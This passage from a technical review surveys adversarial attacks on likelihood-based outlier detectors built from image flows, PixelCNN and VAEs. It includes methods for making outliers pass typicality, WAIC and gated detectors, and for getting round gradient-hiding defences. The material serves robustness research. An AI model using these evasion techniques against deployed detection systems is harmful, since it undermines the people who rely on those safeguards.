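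If the detector checks both terms, the attacker must lower both at once. That may be harder, since a code that is likely under the prior might decode to something unlike the outlier. FGSM takes only one step, so the experiment provides little evidence of how hard this is. WAIC also detected these inputs perfectly, but the attack targeted the bound, not WAIC.

### Images crafted against a classifier

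Osada and colleagues tested four corrected scores on CIFAR-10 photographs altered to fool an image classifier. They used PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small ℓ2 change that makes the classifier fail by a chosen margin. The detectors were based on Glow. "Latent typicality" is the distance between the length of an image's code and its expected length, √3072.

| Score | PGD, ε = 2/256 | PGD, ε = 8/256 | Carlini–Wagner, margin 0 | Carlini–Wagner, margin 10 |
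|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAIC | 41.8% | 73.2% | 47.9% | 46.1% |
| Likelihood ratio | 59.1% | 76.1% | 52.3% | 54.4% |
| Complexity | 60.7% | 98.8% | 51.3% | 53.0% |
| Latent typicality | 75.2% | 99.0% | 51.1% | 54.2% |

The Carlini–Wagner images reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, but all four scores detected them at close to chance, even though the attack wasn't designed to evade the detectors. The high detection figures for the stronger PGD attack don't show that complexity or typicality would withstand an attacker who tried to evade them.

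To see why typicality failed, Osada and colleagues split each code of 3,072 numbers into parts of 2,688 and 384. In the Carlini–Wagner images both parts had unusual lengths, but the differences cancelled out, so the length of the whole code looked normal. Their own score, which measures numerical errors when a flow inverts its own output, reached about 95% on these images. They left adaptive attacks on it to future work.

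### What an attacker has to match

The rest of this section is analysis, not experimental results.

To fool a typicality test, an attacker has to bring the score close to a target instead of pushing it as far as possible in one direction, as with plain likelihood. In practice this is hardly more difficult. Under Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow model, SVHN house numbers average about 2.4 bits per dimension, and CIFAR-10 photographs, which set the target, about 3.5. Gradually adding noise to a house number moves its score from below the target to above it, so some amount of noise must give the target score. An attacker who can read the score could find that amount by repeatedly halving the range, and ten readings would narrow it a thousandfold. Judging by Kim and Yoon's experiment with noisy SVHN images, noise with a standard deviation below 0.01 should be enough.

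An attacker who controls the whole batch can still pass a batch test. Eleven house-number images with average scores and one image of random noise have a mean of 3.50 bits per dimension, compared with 3.46 for CIFAR-10. The test checks only the mean, so it can accept this batch even though none of the 12 images looks typical on its own.

To fool WAIC, an attacker still maximizes a score, but one that combines the likelihoods from five models. The attacker needs the gradients of all five and must raise their likelihoods without making them diverge, which takes about five times as much computation per step. The extra models would offer real protection only if changes that raise one model's likelihood tended not to raise the others'. Schirrmeister and colleagues found near-identical rankings across Glow models, which suggests that such changes do tend to raise the others'.

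The complexity correction blocks the easiest attack, blurring the image, because blurring shrinks both the compressed size and the code length under the flow. The attacker now needs an image with a short code length under the flow but a large compressed size. Compressors also have no useful gradient, so ordinary PGD can't optimize the full score. Neither obstacle guarantees robustness, because an attacker can replace the compressor with a differentiable approximation, or try many small edits and keep those that lower the score.

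A background model gives no such protection, because both networks in the likelihood ratio are differentiable. PGD can follow the difference between their gradients, and the attacker may succeed by exploiting a weakness in either network to raise p, lower p₀, or both.

Likelihood regret contains an optimisation of its own, but an attacker doesn't need to differentiate through it. After finding the best code distribution for an image, the attacker can hold it fixed while computing the gradient of the score's first term, because small changes to the distribution near its optimum have no first-order effect on that term. Each attack step therefore needs one refitting run and two ordinary gradients. The attacker is trying to produce an outlier whose codes the encoder already guesses almost perfectly, which makes the regret close to zero.

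Against SPEM, an attacker targets the classifier that supplies its features instead of the flow. The attacker alters an image of a house number until its ResNet-152 features closely match those of any one CIFAR-10 photograph. As λ approaches 1, the added noise disappears, leaving the flow's plain likelihood, which already favours house numbers. ResNet-152's weights are public, so the attacker can prepare most of the attack without access to the detector.

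An attacker has more values to match when a score is built from many numbers. Against Montazeran and Köthe's Glow, a crafted input has to produce ordinary gradient norms in every layer, but those norms are differentiable, so an attacker can optimize for them directly. The circuit test of Bhumika K and colleagues compares more than 100 averages in a typical configuration, but each is a probability between 0 and 1. One input in a batch of 1,000 can therefore shift any average by at most 0.001, so an attacker who sends a single bad input among normal ones may not need to craft it.

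## Can gradient attacks make outliers look likely to a flow or autoregressive model?

Gradient attacks can make a flow assign some outliers about the same likelihood as normal images, although the published tests on flows that take raw pixels as input are few and small. The same attacks are far better at making normal images look extremely unlikely. There is even less evidence on autoregressive models. The clearest results come from factory inspection, where changes of 2 pixel levels out of 255 reduce the AUROC of flow-based detectors from nearly perfect to close to 0.

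### Narrow directions

Take a two-dimensional Gaussian centred on the origin, with a variance of 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. Up to a constant, its log-density in nats is

log p(x) = −x₁²/2 − 50·x₂²

An outlier at (0, 1) is ten standard deviations out along the narrow axis, and its log-density is 50 nats below the peak. Moving it 0.5 towards the centre along that axis raises its log-density by 37.5 nats, to 12.5 below the peak, which multiplies its density by about 10¹⁶. Moving it along the wide axis can't raise its density, because its first coordinate is already 0. An outlier at (10, 0) has the same log-density as the first, but moving it 0.5 towards the centre along the wide axis raises that by only 4.9 nats.

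Images have many narrow directions, in which they vary little, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a standard deviation of 50 levels and a correlation of 0.99. Raising both by 8 levels moves the pair 0.16 standard deviations along its wide direction. Raising one by 8 and lowering the other by 8 moves the pair 2.3 standard deviations along its narrow direction.

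Pope and colleagues worked out the best attack on a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance K, for an attacker who wants to make a normal input look unlikely within an ℓ2 budget ε. They write K as UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the distribution's axes and each λᵢ is the variance along one of them. The vector c = Uᵀ(μ − x) is the displacement from the input to the mean, measured along those axes. (Their theorem misprints c as UᵀK, but the proof in the appendix has the correct definition.) The best change along axis i is

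δᵢ = cᵢ / (1 − 2ηλᵢ)

Here η is the value for which the whole change has length ε and 2ηλᵢ is at least 1 on every axis. The denominators are then negative, so the input moves away from the mean. The denominator is closest to zero on the narrowest axis, so most of the change is along that axis. With the variances above and ε = 0.5, an ordinary point at (1, 0.1) moves 0.008 along the wide axis and 0.5 along the narrow one, and its log-likelihood falls by about 17.5 nats.

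An attacker who wants an outlier accepted can use the same formula with a negative η. Every denominator is then above 1, so each coordinate moves part of the way to the mean, and the fraction is largest along the narrow axes. An outlier at (1, 1) would move 0.5 along the narrow axis and 0.01 along the wide one.

### PGD against Glow and RealNVP

Pope and colleagues then applied PGD to the log-likelihoods of real flows, using Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on LSUN Bedroom, a collection of bedroom photographs. They attacked normal images with ℓ∞ budgets measured in pixel levels. The table gives average bits per dimension over the test images.

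| Budget ε | CIFAR-10 | LSUN Bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 14 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 320 | 15.2 |
| 8 | 2,000,000 | 27.0 |

An attack that changes pixel values by one level, the smallest change an 8-bit image can store, nearly doubles the code length of a CIFAR-10 photograph. With a two-level change, the photograph needs 14 bits per value, compared with 8 for storing the raw value. A detector that thresholds this likelihood would raise a false alarm on nearly any image the attacker chose.

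A Gaussian explains only part of the table. Under any Gaussian, doubling the budget multiplies the damage by two to four. The LSUN results stay near the bottom of that range, then fall below it at larger budgets, levelling off at 36.4 bits per dimension for ε = 32. On CIFAR-10, the damage grows about 30-fold between ε = 2 and ε = 4, and more than 6,000-fold between ε = 4 and ε = 8. Glow's coupling layers multiply values by exp(s), and s depends on the input, so a crafted input can probably make one layer's error much larger in the next.

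The average of 2 million also exaggerates the effect on a typical image. The score of one CIFAR-10 frog image rose from 1.6 to 150 bits per dimension at ε = 8, which suggests that a minority of images with enormous scores dominates the average.

RealNVP was also vulnerable. At ε = 8, fifty PGD steps raised the average from 2.9 to 24.9 bits per dimension on CelebA faces, and from 2.7 to 19.8 on bedrooms. Random noise raised the averages only to 5.8 and 4.8. The scores were still rising between 20 and 50 steps, so a longer attack would probably have raised them further.

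The attack on outliers started from images of uniform random noise and raised their likelihood under Glow. With a budget of 8 levels, one image reached 4.2 bits per dimension, against an average of 3.4 for unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. That is about 2,460 bits per image worse than the average photograph, though Pope and colleagues describe it as on a par with normal images.

However, 4.2 bits per dimension is close to the lowest that any attack of this size could reach from pure noise. Changing each pixel value by up to 8 levels allows at most 17 options per value, or 4.09 bits. Because a model's probabilities sum to 1, at most 2^(3,072·b) small colour images can have a code of b bits per dimension or shorter. If b + 4.09 is below 8, there are too few of these images for a typical noise image to have one within reach. The limit is therefore about 3.9 bits per dimension for any model, though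 it is only approximate for a flow, whose density can have narrow spikes. No such general limit applies to outliers with more structure than noise.

This makes noise a demanding starting point, but Pope and colleagues attacked no other kind of outlier. They showed individual images and reported no AUROC, so their results don't show what share of crafted outliers a detector would accept. A better test would start from natural outliers that the flow correctly rejects, such as CIFAR-10 photographs given to a Glow trained on SVHN. SVHN's house numbers would not be a useful starting point for attacking a CIFAR-10 model, because plain likelihood already accepts them.

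*An Algorithm for Out-Of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder* (2020) reports that its attack can arbitrarily manipulate the likelihood Glow assigns to an outlier, and can make it approximately equal to a normal image's. Matching a normal image's likelihood would also defeat a typicality test.

### Why training on attacked images leaves outliers unprotected

In adversarial training, the model learns from images attacked with PGD. When Pope and colleagues trained Glow this way on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels and ten PGD steps, attacked test images scored 5.8 bits per dimension instead of 2 million, but the score of clean images worsened from 3.4 to 4.7. To reduce this loss, they used hybrid adversarial training, in which half of each batch is clean images and half is attacked ones. With this method, clean images scored 3.6 and attacked ones 5.9.

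In principle, a flexible model can gain this protection with almost no loss of likelihood on clean images. If it assigns half its probability to clean images and half to attacked ones, each clean image keeps at least half its former probability. This lowers the log-likelihood by at most one bit per image, or 0.0003 bits per dimension, so most of the actual loss of 0.2 bits per dimension probably comes from the limits of the network or its training.

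A single Gaussian can't divide its probability this way. Pope and colleagues show that if the Gaussian has equal variance in all directions, each round of adversarial training increases the variance and leaves the mean unchanged. Attacks then change the likelihood of a normal input less, but the model assigns lower likelihood to clean inputs.

The same widening makes outliers harder to detect. Taken alone, the narrow axis from the earlier example has a variance of 0.01. If an attacker pushes every normal point outwards by 0.5 and the model is refitted to the results, the variance rises to 0.34. An unmodified outlier at 1, which was 49.5 nats less likely than a normal point at 0.1 before retraining, is then only 1.5 nats less likely.

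A flow is more flexible than a Gaussian, so its trade-off need not be as severe, but neither training method directly lowers the likelihood of outliers. To avoid false alarms on attacked photographs, a detector built on the hybrid Glow also has to accept images that score around 5.9 bits per dimension, which leaves considerable room for outliers to pass. Pope and colleagues report results for the hybrid model only on normal images. Training it to resist crafted outliers would require examples of outliers to attack, which designers usually lack.

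The theory has a gap even for normal images. Suppose the attacker adds the same perturbation to every image. For a Gaussian, the most damaging perturbation lies along the direction of least variance. Retraining on the shifted images moves the mean by the same amount but leaves the covariance unchanged, so the attacker can add the perturbation again with the same effect.

### Natural outliers with altered colours

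Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested this directly on natural outliers, though without gradients, in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*. They trained Glow and the autoregressive model PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10. Then, using only the detector's score, they searched for edits that made SVHN house numbers and CelebA faces look as familiar as possible.

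One search adjusted brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Another rotated, moved, scaled and sheared the image. A third generated new outliers by varying a 64-dimensional code in StyleGAN2, an image generator trained on the outlier dataset. At each step, the search made a small random change and kept it if the image scored as more familiar. It occasionally kept a change that made the image score as less familiar, to avoid getting stuck. After 2,000 steps, it returned the most familiar-scoring image it had found. The table gives AUROCs when the attacker alters only the outliers.

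| Outliers | Model | Unaltered | Small pixel changes | Rotation, scale, shear | Colour | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Glow | 6.9% | 7.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | PixelCNN++ | 7.6% | 7.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CelebA | Glow | 54.2% | 54.7% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| CelebA | PixelCNN++ | 63.9% | 64.4% | 8.5% | 0.3% | 5.3% |

The CelebA rows matter more because house numbers fool both models even when unaltered. Adjusting four colour settings is enough to make almost every face look more likely than almost every CIFAR-10 photograph. The most successful images were very blurry, with large areas of a single tone, which is expected because simple images get high likelihoods. Some may have lost most of their content, which would make them less useful to an attacker who wants a particular picture to be accepted.

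CSI, a detector that measures distances between features learned without labels, still performed well after the colour search, scoring 99.2% on SVHN and 85.5% on CelebA. Yoon and colleagues suggest that training with similar edits helped it.

The failure of the small pixel changes is weak evidence of robustness. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 2.6 levels, and it estimated gradients by changing values and measuring the effect on the score. In 20,000 steps, it could test each of the 3,072 values only six or seven times. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that an attack with direct access to gradients should be stronger.

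### Gradients through a PixelCNN

PixelCNN at first seemed promising for detecting crafted inputs. *PixelDefend* (2017) proposed that images crafted to fool a classifier lie where the density of natural images is low. Its PixelCNN, trained on CIFAR-10 without information about the classifier or the attacks, gave noticeably different likelihoods to clean images and to images from several kinds of attack.

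Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) first reproduced this result in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. Their PixelCNN averaged 3.02 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images. A threshold of 4.68 flagged 1% of those images and 99.7% of images that PGD had altered by up to 8 levels to fool a classifier.

They then gave the attacker access to the PixelCNN and minimised both goals together:

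J(x) + λ·(−log p(x))

J is negative when the classifier gets the image wrong, and λ sets how heavily the attack weights likelihood. With this change, detection fell from 99.7% to 0%. The attacked images fooled the classifier and were more likely under the PixelCNN than the original photographs.

A gradient attack can raise an autoregressive model's likelihood considerably within a small budget. However, this attack started from normal photographs, which were already likely, and only had to recover the likelihood lost in fooling the classifier. An attacker starting from an outlier may need a larger increase. The detection threshold was 1.66 bits per dimension above the average photograph, which suggests how much room an attacker has. Pope and colleagues' noise image was only 0.8 above the average for Glow. If Glow's scores for photographs vary as much as PixelCNN's, a detector set to 1% false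 alarms would have accepted that image.

Part of the reason the evidence is thin may be technical. *PixelDefend* tried to raise the likelihood by gradient descent, but it fell. Uesato and colleagues got the method to work by replacing PixelCNN's separate probabilities for 256 pixel values with the smooth distribution used in PixelCNN++. The original method probably failed because separate probabilities have no slope from one value to the next, so the gradient shows how a pixel affects the predictions for later pixels, but not whether the pixel's own value should go up or down. This makes the model awkward to attack but not robust, since an attacker can substitute the smooth version.

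### The likelihood bound of a VAE

A VAE offers the attacker two ways to improve its score, because the ELBO differs from the true log-likelihood by the encoder's error:

ELBO(x) = log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

An attacker can raise an image's ELBO by making the image more likely or by making its codes easier for the encoder to guess. Suppose an outlier has a log-likelihood of −1,500 nats and an encoder error of 300 nats, giving an ELBO of −1,800. Removing the error would raise the ELBO by 300 nats even if the image became no more likely. An attacker can probably gain the most this way on unfamiliar images.

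Direct tests are scarce here too. Pope and colleagues describe the attacks that Kos, Fischer and Song published in 2018 against VAEs and a related model, the VAE-GAN. Those attacks manipulated the models' reconstructions and how other systems used their codes, but did not target likelihood. Choi and colleagues' one-step FGSM attack did target the likelihood bound and reduced its AUROC to almost 0, but one small experiment is weak evidence about larger VAEs or other perturbation budgets.

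### Flows over learned features

Industrial detectors usually apply a flow to features from a pretrained image network, which makes ordinary detection much more accurate. In 2024, Cao and colleagues attacked two such detectors, CFlow and FastFlow, with PGD, changing each pixel value by at most 2/255. They used three collections of product photographs (MVTec AD, VisA and BTAD). The table gives average AUROCs before and after the attack.

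| Dataset | CFlow before | CFlow after | FastFlow before | FastFlow after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 96.0% | 0% | 98.5% | 2.3% |
| VisA | 87.4% | 0% | 89.5% | 0.2% |
| BTAD | 93.7% | 1.1% | 92.8% | 11.7% |

These attacks altered images of both normal and defective parts, so the results do not show how much less an attacker would have achieved by altering only the defective ones. Still, the budget was very small. Even a much tighter ℓ2 budget of 0.2 left CFlow at 10.3% and FastFlow at 9.9% on MVTec AD. By comparison, changing every value of a 256×256 colour image by 2/255 has an ℓ2 size of 3.5.

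The weakest part of these systems may be the pretrained network rather than the flow. CFA, which has no flow and scores adapted features by distance, fell from 99.2% to 0.2% on MVTec AD under attack. PGD differentiates through the whole system, so it can exploit the pretrained network's sensitivity to small changes regardless of how the features are scored. Better features solve much of the problem with natural outliers, but the network that produces them is a second one that an attacker can exploit.

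Adversarial training did not protect FastFlow. On BTAD, its AUROC under attack was 4.9% with adversarial training and 11.7% without it. Cao and colleagues point out that when a detector's training data is all normal, adversarial training can use only attacked normal images, which leaves anomalies unprotected. The hybrid Glow has the same gap. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images also failed to protect FastFlow. On four MVTec AD categories, the model trained with noise averaged 99.2% on clean images and 0.45% on attacked ones.

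### Defences that hide the gradient

Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues (2021), in *InFlow*, claim that a flow can reliably detect outliers, including adversarial attacks, if it has what they call an attention mechanism. The mechanism is a gate c(x) that equals 1 for inputs it considers normal and 0 for the rest. It multiplies the scale and shift in every coupling layer:

v = u·exp(c(x)·s) + c(x)·t

When c(x) = 1, the model is an ordinary flow. When c(x) = 0, the layers leave the input unchanged, and the model scores the raw pixel values under the Gaussian prior. The networks can only output non-negative values of s, so the volume term can only raise the likelihood of images that pass the gate, and detection therefore depends mostly on the gate. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, InFlow reached an AUROC of 100% on SVHN, CelebA and several other datasets, but only 55.6% on Tiny ImageNet.

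The gate tests 50 images at a time by comparing them with 250 normal ones. An encoder first reduces each image to 32 numbers. The gate then computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two groups, which is large when images within each group resemble each other more than they resemble images in the other group. It shuffles the images between the groups 100 times and recalculates the MMD each time. If the original MMD is significantly larger than the shuffled values at the 5% level, the gate blocks the whole batch.

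Kumar and colleagues adversarially perturbed screens from three Atari games to make game-playing networks choose bad actions, then checked whether InFlow detected the perturbed screens. The AUROC was between 97% and 100% for Breakout and between 88% and 98% for Enduro, but only 60% to 65% for RoadRunner. The attacks were not optimized to fool InFlow, so the experiment is closer to a test on unusual noise than to a test of robustness.

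InFlow also did poorly on ordinary noise. Its AUROC was 22.9% on CIFAR-10 photographs with the mildest level of Gaussian noise, which means that it tended to rate the noisy copies as more likely than the training images.

PGD would make no progress against the gate as it stands, because c(x) jumps between 0 and 1 and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Uesato and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. They use "obscurity" to mean the gap between a model's actual vulnerability and its apparent vulnerability under a particular attack. One classifier they tested first compressed each image with JPEG, which blocks gradients. It kept 15% accuracy against attacks built for the same classifier without compression. When they instead estimated gradients from pairs of nearby images, made by randomly changing all pixels at once, accuracy fell to 0%.

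An easier attack on InFlow would ignore the shuffling and use PGD to reduce the MMD itself. This is possible because the MMD is a smooth function of the 32 features and the encoder is differentiable. An attacker who controls a single image might just need it to arrive in a batch with 49 normal ones. Once the gate opens, InFlow behaves like an ordinary flow, and Kumar and colleagues' own RealNVP gives outliers higher likelihoods than the faces it trained on. This report cites no published attack on InFlow that tests this reasoning, but the Atari results give no reason to doubt it.

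von Baußnern, Otterbach and colleagues (2021), in *DAAIN*, rely on secrecy more openly. Their detector watches a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, and fits a flow to a fixed sample of its internal activations. They say it can withstand an attacker with full access to the labelling network, provided that the attacker can't access the detector or can't find out which activations it samples. That is a weaker guarantee than surviving an adaptive attack, since one leaked list of activations would remove it.

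Von Baußnern and colleagues found that their flow's likelihood did not fall on attacked images or other outliers, so they scored the flow's codes instead. Their best scoring rule used histograms of the code values. Its AUROC averaged 72.3% over natural and adversarial changes, but the attacks were not designed to evade it.

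## Can class-conditional flows reject ambiguous and adversarial images?

Class-conditional flows fail to reject many ambiguous and adversarial photographs, although they do better on handwritten digits. These flows are generative classifiers, with a separate likelihood p(x|y) for each class y. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) tested whether these likelihoods can be used to detect images that belong to no class or that an attacker has altered.

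There were good reasons to expect class-conditional flows to reject these images. An ordinary classifier can ignore anything in an image that doesn't help it choose a label, but an invertible flow can't discard any of its input, which might make it harder to fool. Suppose an attacker wants a photograph of a cat to pass as a dog. If the changes only make the image less likely under the cat class, it will be unlikely under every class and the detector will reject it. To avoid rejection, the attacker has to make the cat picture about as likely under the dog class as real photographs of dogs are, which a good model of dogs ought to prevent.

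An image halfway between a cat and a dog should also score badly. Fetaya and colleagues argue that in an accurate classifier, the likelihood under a class has to fall towards the boundary with the other classes. But accuracy only requires the ratio between the likelihoods to change. Suppose a photograph has a log-likelihood of −7,000 nats as a cat and −7,020 as a dog. If the photograph changes until both log-likelihoods are −6,900, it has reached the boundary and become more likely under both classes.

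### How little the label is worth

Maximum-likelihood training minimises the average of −log p(x, y), which has two parts:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

The last term is the code length of the label. A model that assigns equal probability to all ten classes needs log 10 = 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits, to encode it. At 3.5 bits per dimension, the pixels of a CIFAR-10 photograph take about 10,750 bits. Predicting the label perfectly would therefore shorten the total code by at most 0.03%, and improving the pixel predictions by 0.001 bits per dimension would shorten it by about as much.

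Trying to learn the labels can even make the score worse, because the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. If a model gives the correct class a probability of one in ten billion, the penalty is 23 nats, ten times the penalty for ignoring the labels.

The same arithmetic explains why a wrong label doesn't make an image look like an outlier. For a classifier to be 99.999% sure of the correct class, it is enough for the log-likelihood under that class to exceed all the others by

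log 10 + log(0.99999/0.00001) ≈ 13.8 nats

(Fetaya and colleagues give this gap as about 6, in base-10 logarithms.) Log-likelihoods of images are in the thousands and differ between images by much more than 13.8 nats. For the PixelCNN that Uesato and colleagues attacked, the threshold that rejected 1% of real photographs was about 5,100 bits above the average code length. A gap of 13.8 nats is about 20 bits, so replacing the correct label with the wrong one would move a photograph of average code length about 1/250 of the way to that threshold. Fetaya and colleagues compared the likelihoods of test images under the correct class and the most likely wrong class, and found that the gap was far smaller than the variation among images.

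Conditioning on the class also changes the novelty score very little. With ten equally common classes, p(x) is the average of the ten class likelihoods, so it lies between a tenth of the highest one and the highest one. Log p(x) is therefore within 2.3 nats of the highest class log-likelihood. A detector that thresholds the highest class likelihood ranks images almost exactly as it would using p(x) from the same network, and it can share unconditional flows' tendency to assign high likelihood to smooth, simple images.

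### An almost perfect model with undetected errors

Fetaya and colleagues prove that even a nearly perfect model can't guarantee detection. Their counterexample uses two equally common classes in d dimensions, spread evenly over a ball and two shells around it. The table gives each class's share of probability in each region for d = 3,072, the number of values in a small colour image, and a thin inner shell of width Δ = 0.01.

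| Region | Class 0, data | Class 0, model | Class 1, data and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 1 | λ₁ = 0.001 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | λ₂ = 0.00001 |
| Shell from 1 to 1.01 | 0.999 | almost 1 | 0 |
| Shell from 2 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.99999 |

The model describes class 1 exactly. For class 0, it wrongly spreads the probability evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.01. This ball has 1.01³⁰⁷² ≈ 1.9 × 10¹³ times the volume of the ball of radius 1, so the model puts almost none of class 0's probability in the inner ball.

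In the inner ball, class 0 is actually 100 times as common as class 1, so class 0 is correct with 99% probability. The model compares 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ for class 0 with 10⁻⁵ for class 1, so it predicts class 1 and gives class 0 a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

Just under half of all inputs lie in the thin shell, where the model correctly assigns them to class 0. An attacker can move any of them inwards by at most 0.01 to reach the inner ball, where the model confidently misclassifies them. The model's density rises by a factor of about 190 million as the input moves inwards, so a detector that looks for low likelihood will not flag the altered input.

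Maximum likelihood minimises the divergence from the data p to the model q, which here is

KL(p ‖ q) ≈ ½·[λ₁·log(λ₁(1+Δ)^d) + (1−λ₁)·log(1−λ₁)] ≈ 0.011 nats

That is about 0.000005 bits per dimension, far too little to show up in any published comparison of image models. Fetaya and colleagues in one place name the opposite divergence, KL(q ‖ p), as the one that maximum likelihood minimises, but this slip doesn't affect the proof, which makes both divergences small. KL(q ‖ p) is 0.0005 nats here. In high enough dimensions, Fetaya and colleagues can make both divergences, the attacker's step and the model's uncertainty about its wrong answer as small as they like.

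A detector that also rejected very high likelihoods would catch all the attacked inputs, because their density is higher than that of 99.95% of normal data, and it would raise false alarms on only 0.05% of normal data. This defense would fail if the example were changed slightly so that another 5% of the normal data filled a separate ball of radius 1.003. Those data would have about the same density as the attacked inputs, so rejecting one group by likelihood would mean rejecting the other.

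A more serious limitation is that the example depends on an unusual arrangement of the data, and the proof doesn't show that photographs have it. Fetaya and colleagues ask whether such attacks succeed because of the model or the data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) provide indirect evidence in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*. They assume that a generator turns Gaussian codes into images of each class and stretches distances by at most a factor L. Any region of codes that a classifier gets wrong must then grow at a known minimum rate as the attacker's budget increases. If the classifier has at least 5% errors and the budget equals L, accuracy under attack can't exceed about 75%.

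They estimated such limits for generated versions of MNIST and ImageNet images, and found that the best robust classifiers were far below them. This suggests that the data allow for better models. But the limits are upper bounds that perhaps no classifier can reach, and they apply to classifiers that must label every input, not to those that can reject some.

### The price of accuracy

Fetaya and colleagues modified the flow Glow, replacing its single Gaussian over codes with ten, one for each class. The volume term is the same for every class, so classification depends only on where the code lies among the ten Gaussians.

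They trained it in three ways. The base version used plain maximum likelihood. The reweighted version minimised

−log p(x|y)/D − log p(y|x)

where D is the number of pixel values, so for CIFAR-10 the label counts about 3,072 times as much as it normally would. The split version reserved a small part of the code for the label and gave extra weight to the loss on that part.

| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST bits per dimension | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 bits per dimension |
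|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.9% | 0.95 | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Reweighted | 99.0% | 1.10 | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Split | 99.3% | 1.00 | 84.0% | 3.53 |

On CIFAR-10, reweighting raises accuracy by 26 percentage points but worsens the likelihood by 0.07 bits per dimension, or about 215 bits per image. This loss is about 65 times the 3.3 bits that a label can contribute, so plain maximum likelihood does not favor this tradeoff. Other remedies, including heavier-tailed distributions over the codes and softened labels, brought little or no improvement.

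The autoregressive model PixelCNN++ shows the same trade-off, so invertibility is not the cause. It reached 25.5% accuracy at 3.05 bits per dimension with plain training, and 85.8% at 3.34 after reweighting. Fetaya and colleagues do not report how this model responds to ambiguous or attacked images.

In *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020) explain why plain maximum likelihood fails to keep classes apart in a class-conditional flow. It pulls each image's code towards the centre of its own class but doesn't push it away from the other centres, so the centres drift together until the model is effectively an ordinary flow without classes. Putting extra weight on −log p(y|x) pushes the code away from the other centres, because this term falls when the other classes become less likely.

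Their new loss cut the classification error on CIFAR-10 from 61.75% to 10.27%, while bits per dimension rose from 4.81 to 5.25. At the setting they recommend, this loss is

−log p(x)/D − log p(y|x)

which is almost the same as the reweighted loss of Fetaya and colleagues. Substituting −log p(x) − log p(y|x) for −log p(x, y) shows that the two differ only by a constant and by 1/3,072 in the weight on the label. The lower error of Ardizzone and colleagues therefore probably comes from the network and other training details.

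The version of the flow that classified better was, on average, worse at detecting novelty. With a typicality test on single images, it had an average AUROC of 68.8% over four outlier sets, compared with 73.9% for the other version. On small ImageNet photographs, the hardest of the four sets, both versions scored about 55%.

### Images halfway between two classes

Fetaya and colleagues produced ambiguous images by blending two real images, x₀ and x₁, from different classes:

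x_α = α·x₁ + (1−α)·x₀

As α goes from 0 to 1, one image fades into the other. The experiment started only from images that the model classified correctly and the detector accepted, and checked 100 values of α for each pair.

On MNIST, the flow behaved as hoped. The likelihood dropped between the two digits, and only 0.5% of the 1,487 pairs stayed above the detection threshold throughout the blend. On CIFAR-10, all 1,179 pairs did, even though the threshold was strict enough that only 78.6% of real test images passed it. This is partly because the starting images were chosen from those that had already passed. But the blends were also slightly more likely on average than the real photographs at either end.

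Lower contrast probably accounts for much of this. An equal blend of two unrelated photographs with the same pixel variance has half that variance. Its contrast is therefore 0.71 times as high, and each pixel value takes about half a bit less to encode. The blend also contains the edges of both photographs, which take extra bits, and in these experiments the two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out. On MNIST, the black backgrounds stay black, and the strokes turn grey where the digits don't overlap. Real digits rarely contain large areas of grey, so the blend looks unusual.

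Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, offer a different explanation. A flow can stretch and bend a connected distribution but can't split it, so it has trouble modelling separate groups of images and leaves some density between them. They used blends of CIFAR-10 images as outliers and measured an AUROC of 59% for Glow and 71% for PixelCNN++. PixelCNN++ is autoregressive and doesn't have this constraint, so its better score fits their explanation. But it still misses many blends, so the constraint can't be the only cause.

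More recent models have improved only modestly on this test. *Learning Energy-Based Models by Cooperative Diffusion Recovery Likelihood* (2023) lists AUROCs of 51% for Glow, 64% for NVAE (a large VAE), and 75% for the best model, which is energy-based.

### Attacks on the classifier and the detector

People can easily spot a blend of two photographs. Fetaya and colleagues also tested attacks that make changes too small to see, only some of which targeted the detector.

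One was the gradient-based Carlini–Wagner attack, with an added penalty to fool the detector as well. The penalty applies whenever the image's negative log-likelihood exceeds the detection threshold.

The boundary attack needs only the model's decisions, not its gradients. It starts from an image that already has the wrong label and moves towards the original in small random steps, keeping only those that preserve the wrong label. To include the detector, the experimenters treated every rejected image as belonging to an extra "non-image" class. The attack normally starts from random noise, which the detector always rejects, so they started from a real image of the target class instead.

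The table gives the results for the reweighted model. "Fooled" is the share of attacks that fooled the classifier, and "undetected" is the share that fooled it and passed the detector.

| Dataset | Attack | Classifier targeted: fooled | Classifier targeted: undetected | Both targeted: fooled | Both targeted: undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0% | 100% | 17% |
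| MNIST | Boundary | 82% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 97% | 0% | 99% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% |

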